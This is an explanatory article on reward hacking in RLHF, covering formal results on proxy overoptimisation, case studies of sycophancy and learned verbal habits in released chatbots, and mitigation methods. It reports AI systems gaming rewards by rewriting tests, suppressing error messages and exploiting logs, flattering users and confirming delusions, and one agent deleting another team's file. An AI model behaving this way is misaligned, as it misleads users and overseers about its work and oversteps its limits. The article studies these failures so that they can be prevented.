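In the *extremal* effect, optimisation leads to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. Suppose annotators compared answers with up to three worked examples and preferred those with more. The reward model may learn that every example adds a point, and the policy may then write thirty, even though the rule doesn't hold outside the range of the data. A measure can also stop working past some limit. For example, a reward model that takes only the first 1,000 tokens as input can't score anything after them.

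The *causal* effect arises when the policy changes something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length, but making an answer longer doesn't in itself make it more informative.

The *adversarial* effect occurs when an agent manipulates the measure for its own ends. In a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. The software agent that suppresses error messages to get a better rating is a comparable case in RLHF. Gao and colleagues didn't expect to see this effect in their 2022 experiment because their models were too weak, and they warned that their curves might not hold for more capable models. In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed rewriting tests and exploiting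 logs among the typical forms of reward hacking by agents.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. With $J$ for a policy's average true reward and $\tilde J$ for its average proxy reward, a proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies such that

$$\tilde J(\pi) < \tilde J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) > J(\pi')$$

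Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed plan.

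This changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point on both measures. Cleaning the whole house on a random 40% of days and nothing on the others earns an average of 0.8 on the proxy and 1.2 on the true reward, so the two measures rank these two policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that in any finite task where all randomised policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives all policies the same value.

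Average reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so each reward function increases in a particular direction in the space of these frequencies. Unless the proxy and the true reward have the same direction, some small change in the policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. This holds even among policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, because small changes are still possible among them. The theorem covers language models, which choose tokens at random from probabilities that training can adjust in small steps.

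If only a finite number of policies are available, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. One can construct it by gradually turning the direction of the true reward until two policies with different rewards become tied, and stopping before any ranking reverses.

Hackability is weak evidence that optimising a proxy will lower true reward, though. The definition requires only that some change of policy would raise the proxy score and lower the true reward, and training may never make that change. It also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward, which optimisation is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, and concede that their definition is arguably too strict.

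*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition that excludes proxies with no initial connection to the goal and sets a threshold for failure. In the formal version quoted in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it, $\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}$, does worse than the reference:

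$$J(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Gans's example meets both conditions because the correlation is 0.88 and acceptability drops from 0.74 to 0.4. A policy that improves and then loses only part of its gain does not count as reward hacking under this definition.

### Omitted features

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that leave out something people care about. In its model, the world has several attributes and people want more of each, but a shared resource limits how much of everything is possible at once. A robot keeps raising a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes.

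They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising income, the quality of users' engagement, variety and the community's well-being, but their proxy includes only income and engagement. The system's true value is the sum of all four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose income and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. Optimising the proxy first raises the total to 20, when all four equal 5. Further optimisation raises income and engagement to about 7.1 but reduces the other two to 0, so the total falls to 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

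The omitted attributes fall to their minimum because lowering one always frees some of the resource for an attribute in the proxy. The harm depends on how bad that minimum is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true value eventually falls below any chosen level if two conditions hold. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or very undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns can satisfy the first condition, since each further gain in an attribute such as income is worth less, while the losses in other attributes continue.

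The result doesn't depend on the robot's algorithm, but it assumes that nobody intervenes. If the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough, people can get steady improvement by repeatedly updating the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates such problems to the economics of incentives, where an employer rewards what it can measure because it can't fully observe an employee's work.

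Chatbot responses involve similar trade-offs. An answer of limited length can't include every useful caveat and every persuasive detail, so a reward model that gives no credit for caveats will score answers higher when they replace caveats with persuasive detail. But the value a single response can lose is limited, and RLHF usually stops long before the proxy reaches its maximum. The example is therefore more useful for explaining why quality can fall than the theorem is for predicting how far it will fall.

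### The geometry of the turning point

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why true reward often rises before it falls. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later actions less weight if the task uses discounting. The possible frequencies form a region with flat sides and corners. The proxy and the true reward are each a direction in this space, and a policy's return under either reward is its position along that reward's direction.

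Suppose a chatbot receives equal numbers of factual questions and requests for feedback. It can check its facts or not, and it can flatter the user or be candid. The true reward is 1 for checking and −0.3 for flattery, while the proxy gives 1 for checking and 0.5 for flattery. The angle between the reward vectors (1, −0.3) and (1, 0.5) is about 43°.

1. The chatbot starts by checking facts half the time and flattering half the time. For one request of each kind, its true reward is $0.5 - 0.15 = 0.35$.
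2. Training moves in the direction of the proxy and raises checking twice as fast as flattery. When the chatbot checks every fact and flatters 75% of the time, its true reward is $1 - 0.225 = 0.775$.
3. Checking can't rise any further, so training can raise the proxy only through flattery. When the chatbot always flatters, its true reward is 0.7.

In general, if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90° and the policy starts inside the feasible region, moving in the proxy's direction raises the true reward at first. At a boundary, the path has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Each turn also reduces how much proxy reward a step of a given size can gain, which makes a decline in true reward more likely as training continues.

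#### Frequency of a decline

Karwowski and colleagues optimised proxy rewards in grids, randomly generated tasks and branching trees. Each proxy was a mixture of the true reward and another random reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. This shows that the effect doesn't require language models or neural networks. The percentage depends on how the researchers generated the tasks and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for RLHF.

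#### A stopping rule

If developers know that the angle is at most $\theta$, they can stop before any true reward consistent with that bound declines. The rule is to stop when the next step would satisfy

$$\frac{\tilde J(\pi_{i+1}) - \tilde J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert \tilde r \rVert$$

The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance between the two policies' action frequencies, which are denoted by $\eta$. On the right side, $\lVert \tilde r \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction vector, which equals the gain per unit of distance from moving straight along it.

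In the chatbot example, the proxy gains about 1.12 per unit of distance before the turn and 0.5 after it. With $\theta = 43°$, the threshold is 0.77, so training stops at the turn, where true reward is highest. With an incorrect bound of 20°, the threshold is 0.38, so training continues past the turn and true reward falls.

The stopping rule prevented a decline in every test, but it lost an average of 10–44% of the reward, depending on the kind and size of the task. It stops training when any true reward within the angle could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. In the example, if people gave flattery a small positive value of 0.1, a bound of 43° would stop training too early.

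The angle itself is a poor guide for language models. When there is only one decision, its cosine is the correlation between proxy and true reward with all possible responses weighted equally. In Gans's example, this correlation is exactly 0, although it is 0.88 under the reference policy. Equal weighting makes even less sense for text, because almost all possible token sequences are gibberish that no trained policy would write.

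### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a KL penalty can protect against errors in the reward model. They write the proxy score as the true reward $V$ plus an error $X$. The answer depends on how often the reference policy produces responses with very large errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of values above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, like the normal distribution.

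#### Why the penalty fails

Suppose a reward model's errors exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, a heavy-tailed distribution. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses, and otherwise copies the reference policy, raises its average score by more than 1 at a KL divergence of about 0.013. If it instead produces errors above a million once in a million responses, its average score still rises by more than 1, but the divergence is only about 0.00003. If the probability of exceeding $t$ were $e^{-t}$, producing errors above 1,000 once in a thousand responses would require a divergence of about 1.

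Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed score, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy is almost no better than the reference. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although the true reward stays near its starting level. Training may not find these policies, since other policies achieve a high score with a large divergence.

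#### When optimisation keeps working

If the true reward $V$ and the error $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. The ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta} \times e^{X/\beta}$, so it weights high true reward as strongly as it would without the error. When both are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a penalty of $\beta = 0.5$ raises the average score by 4, of which 2 is true reward.

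Gans derives a similar formula for a score that mixes acceptability with a spurious feature. If the feature is independent of acceptability in the reference policy's responses, it cancels out, and training raises acceptability at any penalty strength. In his three-response example, the spurious feature is by far the strongest in the poor response, so training lowers acceptability.

Selecting only responses above a score threshold gives similar results. If the errors are independent of true reward and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true reward of the selected responses eventually returns to the reference level as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal (here, true reward), the highest scores correlate negatively with the goal. A high score still indicates quality at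 moderate thresholds, but at extreme thresholds it mostly indicates a very large error. With independent errors, selection can lose its earlier gain, but it can't make the average true reward worse than the reference level.

Selecting for a high proxy score may not raise true reward, even when the reward model's errors are light-tailed, if those errors depend on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward follows a standard normal distribution and the reward model errs only on responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1. Those errors are normally distributed with mean zero. The very highest scores come from responses in this range with large errors, so strong selection brings the average true reward back to zero.

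#### Measurements of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normally distributed for the smaller model on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's responses, but the distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous.

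Because sampling rarely finds extreme cases, they also searched for token sequences with high Starling scores. A policy that used the best sequence in 1% of its responses would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. The results also come from two fairly small models, so they don't establish that the reward models laboratories use in 2026 have light-tailed errors.

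### Low training error and high regret

A reward model with low average error on its training data can still lead to a bad policy, because optimisation can favour responses that are so rare in that data that errors on them barely affect the average.

Suppose true rewards range from 0 to 1 and the worst possible response makes up 0.1% of the data. The reward model gives that response a score of 1.1 and scores every other response correctly. The model's average error on the data is only 0.0011, but the policy that maximises its score always gives the worst response. That policy's regret, which is how far its true reward falls below the best policy's, is 1, the largest possible.

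A low enough average error does guarantee low regret. If every response makes up at least a share $p$ of the data and the average error is $\varepsilon$, the errors on any two responses add up to at most $\varepsilon/p$, so the policy that maximises the score has a regret of at most $\varepsilon/p$. In the example, keeping regret below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.0001. For language models, most possible responses make up such a small share of the data that no realistic training error would be low enough.

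In a 2024 paper on the perils of optimising learned reward functions, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low error in the learned reward on a given data distribution ensures low regret, but that for any fixed error, some data distributions allow high regret.

Similar problems remain with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, a response with reference probability $p$ becomes about as likely as all the others combined once its score exceeds theirs by about $\beta \ln(1/p)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a one-in-a-thousand response needs a lead of 0.7, and a one-in-a-million response needs 1.4. The required lead only doubles, while the response's weight in the average error falls a thousandfold. The penalty therefore makes rare errors harder to exploit, but a low average error still doesn't rule them out.

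### What the results predict for language models

| Result | Main assumptions | True reward under optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Hackability | Policies can randomise | Can fall, with no prediction for a given run |
| Omitted features | Attributes share a limited resource | Eventually falls, possibly without limit |
| Geometry | Angle below 90° | Rises at first, then may fall |
| Heavy tails, KL near zero | Light-tailed true reward | Can stay near the reference level while the proxy soars |
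| Heavy tails, strong selection | Independent error | Rises, then returns to the reference level |
| Light tails | Independent error, unlimited true reward | Keeps rising |
| Low training error | Rare responses in the data | Can fall to the worst possible level |

The independence assumption is the least plausible for language models, because features of a text such as its tone or level of detail affect both its quality and the reward model's errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) therefore formalises the law without assuming independence.

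The measured decline in true reward also suggests that the proxy's errors depend on true reward, because true reward would keep rising if the errors were independent of it and normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they examined, so they think the decline most likely occurs because responses with large positive errors also tend to be poor. They can't rule out heavier tails in the OpenAI reward models that Gao and colleagues used.

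Wang and colleagues propose the *Proxy Compression Hypothesis* as a possible explanation for this dependence. A reward model compresses many aspects of quality into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score. If fabrication is easier to learn, training will favour it. They add that policies and evaluators can adapt to each other and develop shared blind spots, whereas the theorems above assume a fixed proxy. The hypothesis connects many observed failures, but it isn't a theorem and doesn't predict when quality will start to fall.

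## Distortions found in released language models

The developers of a released chatbot have no gold model for detecting when quality starts to fall. They usually learn of a distortion when users or employees notice odd behavior, and then have to find its cause. To attribute the behavior to a reward, they need evidence that the reward scored it higher than the alternatives and that training on the reward made it more common, but few published cases include both.

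### Longer answers and agreeable answers

Length is the best-established distortion. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Prasann Singhal and colleagues ran RLHF in three settings and found that most of the gain in reward came from longer responses. When they rewarded only length, they reproduced most of the improvement over models trained only on demonstrations. Because they changed the reward directly, the cause is clear, although they tested research models and not commercial products.

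A slight preference for longer answers among annotators can produce this effect. If they pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, a reward model fitted to their choices scores it 0.2 higher. If a policy starts out giving both answers equally often, fully optimizing it against this reward at $\beta = 0.1$ would make it give the longer one 88% of the time.

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in five released assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). When a user questioned a correct answer, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time.

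"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested whether preferences could be responsible for sycophancy, using responses to people who held common misconceptions. The preference model behind Claude 2 favoured a response that agreed with the misconception over a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually favoured a correction with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the response that agreed almost half the time. Human judges did so more than a third of the time. As in the experiments on misled evaluators, people more readily prefer a false claim when they can't easily check it.

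The preference model can't be the only cause of Claude 2's sycophancy, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Some forms of sycophancy did grow during that stage.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI describes the incident in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

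OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether a response is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

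An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user describes a reckless plan, and the model can answer candidly or with flattery. The primary signal scores the candid answer 2 and the flattering one 1, while user feedback scores them 0 and 1.5. If user feedback has a quarter of the total weight, the candid answer still scores higher, at 1.5 to about 1.1. If it has half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 1.25 to 1. Two changes that each move a quarter of the weight to user feedback would therefore look safe when tested separately, but together they would make flattery score higher. OpenAI describes a similar pattern, in which changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data had each looked beneficial on their own.

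Thumbs ratings also differ from the comparisons that reward models usually learn from. The user rates a single response, often before finding out whether its advice was good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The simulated shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment also rated advice before learning how it turned out, and they gave higher ratings to a chatbot whose advice left them worse off.

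#### The missed warnings

OpenAI's checks before launch were mostly favourable, including its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions. But none of the evaluations it used for deployment tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The test was poorly suited to catching the problem because its metrics included thumbs ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on both the test and the reward signal.

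The only warning came from expert testers who talked to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

#### The rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had realized that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

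OpenAI then changed its launch process. It added sycophancy evaluations and said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early.

#### How strong the evidence is

OpenAI's early assessment is that several changes "may have played a part" in the model's flattery, although the case is often attributed to thumbs-up ratings alone. The rollback reversed all the changes at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Isolating the effect of the thumbs signal would require repeating the training without it and leaving everything else in place, and OpenAI reported no such run. The signal is therefore a likely contributor, but the size of its effect is unknown.

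### Goblins and gremlins

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced a more trivial habit much further back in training. Its models had come to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked staff to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming, and their cause remained unknown for several months.

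Creature words increased more sharply with GPT-5.4, and they were especially common in responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The Nerdy system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explained some of the difference. But the use of creature words had also grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it.

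#### The reward audit

The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help compare responses the model had written during reinforcement learning. For the same task, they compared how each reward signal scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with how it scored responses containing neither word. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score responses with these words higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

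Comparing responses to the same task rules out differences between tasks as the reason responses with goblins scored higher. But those responses may also have been more playful in other ways, and the signal may have rewarded the playfulness. Researchers could check this by replacing the creature with another image and scoring the response again. A model whose responses score higher when they mention goblins will still learn to mention them, whether the reward responds to the word itself or to something that usually comes with it.

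OpenAI doesn't say whether this signal came from human comparisons, an AI judge or a mixture of the two, so the case is good evidence about training on an imperfect score of style but weaker evidence about annotators' preferences.

#### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. To find out why, the researchers tracked these mentions during training. As the rate rose in responses with the prompt, it rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. For example, if the rate tripled from 3% to 9% with the prompt, it might triple from 0.1% to 0.3% without it.

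One set of parameters produces every personality, so an update that makes goblins more probable under one prompt can make them more probable under others. Later training can then reinforce the habit. Developers often reuse a model's own responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns by imitation. If the rewarded responses contain goblins, the next model learns from those examples to use the word, writes more responses that contain it, and so supplies more such examples. OpenAI found many cases of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

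The formula for the ideal policy shows how quickly such a loop could work. Suppose that 1% of responses mention a goblin and that these score 0.2 higher than the rest. At $\beta = 0.1$, reinforcement learning multiplies their odds by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, which raises their share to about 7%. If developers fine-tune the next model on a representative sample of these responses and use it as the new reference policy, a second round raises the share to about 36%. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it measures drift only from the latest reference, which already mentions goblins more often than the original did.

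OpenAI's evidence that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt is less direct than its evidence that the reward encouraged it. The habit rose similarly with and without the prompt, as would be expected if it had transferred, but another influence on both conditions could produce the same pattern. As with GPT-4o, OpenAI didn't report a training run that left out only the suspect signal. Still, the evidence against the reward is stronger than in the GPT-4o case, because the researchers measured what the signal favoured and saw the habit grow during training.

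#### The fixes

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. The drop shows that the personality's prompt had contributed to the mentions of goblins, but not that the model's underlying tendency to mention them had changed. In training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words.

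These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. When employees noticed this while testing the model in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to mention them less. Removing a faulty reward does not undo the habits a model has already learned from it, or remove that model's text from the training data of later models.

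### Sycophancy without a known cause

The reward audit explains the creatures but not the overfamiliar tone that prompted the investigation. That tone could have come from a reward for warmth or user approval, from the demonstrations, or from the system prompt.

Tests have found sycophancy in other released models too. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models in simulated scenarios. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic's Claude models were regularly sycophantic and sometimes confirmed a user's delusions. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen a sycophancy rate of 17.0% in a November 2026 report. Both sets of tests measure how a finished model behaves, so they also can't show which part of its training caused the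 sycophancy.

The reward model is a plausible cause of sycophancy because Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes rate agreement above accuracy. But a language model can also learn to agree from the text it imitates. Product features can affect sycophancy too. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made it worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI was also able to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy within hours by changing the system prompt.

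Developers could narrow down the causes of a model's tendency to agree with users by scoring pairs of responses that differ only in whether they agree with the user, and then retraining the model without any signal that favours agreement. Outside researchers can rarely do either with a commercial model because they have no access to its reward signals or training.

### Rewards computed by tests

Flattery doesn't affect unit tests, but passing them is only a proxy for working code, just as user ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, its tracker listed rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate is 62.8%, for Gemini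 3.8 Flash, followed by 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating here includes crossing a boundary as well as fooling a scorer. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using. The estimates are also imprecise, with Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% having a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. These rates are for finished agents, so they can't be used to determine how often the same models exploited their rewards during training, or whether such rewards taught them to cheat.

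## Methods that limit overoptimisation

OpenAI could remove the reward behind the goblins once it knew the cause. More often, developers have to guard against reward model errors that nobody has found yet. They can limit how far the policy moves, make the reward model harder to exploit, or collect comparisons that expose its errors.

### Penalties for leaving the reference policy

A KL penalty or early stopping works without developers knowing where the reward model errs. But they need some measure of true quality to choose the penalty's strength or the stopping point, and a strong penalty suppresses good changes along with bad ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) measured this drawback in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold-model experiment where a quarter of the comparisons had the wrong label. With a single reward model, preventing a decline in the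 gold score required a KL coefficient of 0.2, which left the policy considerably worse than it could have been.

*Correlated Proxies* recommends replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1$$

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, so it grows much faster when the policy favours responses that are rare under the reference model. If a policy always gives a response that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model, the KL divergence is 13.8 and the chi-squared divergence is about a million.

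The recommendation rests on a theorem. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and let $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ be their standard deviations there. If a new policy changes the average proxy reward by $\Delta\tilde J$ and the average true reward by $\Delta J$, then

$$\frac{\Delta J}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta \tilde J}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

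One can derive it in three steps:

1. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward.
2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, no change of policy can raise the average remainder by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.
3. Any proxy gain above $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ must therefore come from the true reward.

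Training should then maximise $\tilde J - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$. In Gans's example with a good, a mediocre and a poor response, $r$ is 0.88 and $\lambda$ is 0.034. The reference policy has a penalised score of 0.55. A policy that always gives the good response scores 0.59, and one that always gives the poor response scores 0.40 because the reference policy gives that response only 2% of the time. The policy that maximises the penalised score gives the good response 95% of the time and the poor one 5%. Its average acceptability is 0.875, slightly above the 0.86 that the best KL coefficient achieves. The penalty also works against heavy-tailed errors if their variance is finite, because the average score can then rise by at most $\tilde\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

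In an RLHF experiment that used a larger reward model as the true reward, the median score was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty, 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 without a penalty. Using either penalty therefore mattered far more than choosing between them, and the difference between their medians was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The researchers reported each penalty at the coefficient that gave the highest true reward, a coefficient that developers can't identify without access to the true reward.

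The choice of penalty matters more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of diabetes care, insulin doses that are each close to the reference policy's can together cause dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in the doses alone gave slightly worse results than the reference policy. Penalising changes in how often each combination of patient state and dose occurred brought the policy close to one trained on the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for single responses, but *Correlated Proxies* predicts that they will diverge as developers train language models on whole conversations and tool use.

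The theorem doesn't supply $r$, which developers can estimate only from samples of the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) relies on the same correlation assumption, so it has the same limitation. A poor reference policy also limits what a penalty can achieve, because a strong penalty keeps the trained policy poor and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out.

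### A target for each reward

When developers add up several rewards with fixed weights, training can push one of them past the point where it still tracks quality. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, instead keep each reward within its useful range. In this method, the policy stays as close as possible to the reference while the average of each reward $J_i$ has to reach a target $\theta_i$. Training works on

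$$-\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sum_i w_i\,\big[J_i(\pi) - \theta_i\big]$$

and adjusts the weights as it goes. The weight $w_i$ rises while reward $i$ is below its target and falls once the reward overshoots.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes finding the target by training policies on the reward model without a KL penalty and plotting their gold scores to find the peak. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a version that searches for the targets during a single training run. They report better evaluation results in experiments with rule-based rewards.

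If there is only one reward model, the ideal policy has the same form as in ordinary RLHF, with $w = 1/\beta$, so the method amounts to choosing $\beta$ automatically. The result depends on the target score. In Gans's example, a target of 0.619 gives an average acceptability of 0.86, but raising the target to 0.63 lowers average acceptability to 0.65, below the reference policy's 0.74. *Correlated Proxies* objects more generally that constraints shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints.

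Other constrained methods only set minimum values for rewards. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) maximises one main reward while keeping the others above set thresholds. This prevents objectives such as safety from being neglected, but it doesn't stop the main reward from rising past its useful range.

### Ensembles of reward models

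Developers can also train several reward models and hope that they make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons with different random seeds and tried three ways of combining their scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$:

- the mean, $\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i$
- the worst case, $\min_i r_i$
- the mean with a penalty for disagreement, $\bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$

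A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold model. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, using ensembles instead of single reward models raised the final gold score by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Optimising the ensemble's worst-case or variance-penalised score led to no overoptimisation, but optimising its mean score did when labels were noisy.

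Under PPO, these two scores still led to some decline, but adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, prevented it with no notable loss of quality. Disagreement among the five models may explain the difference. With noisy labels, disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when training penalised disagreement. Four or five models gave most of the benefit.

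Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles on human comparisons in *Helping or Herding?* and were less optimistic about them. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for every task and model size. The Bradley-Terry model leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary, which makes it hard to combine scores from different reward models. If one reward model adds 5 to every response to a prompt and another adds nothing, the lower of their two scores is a poor guide to which model rates a response less favourably. The researchers therefore added a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

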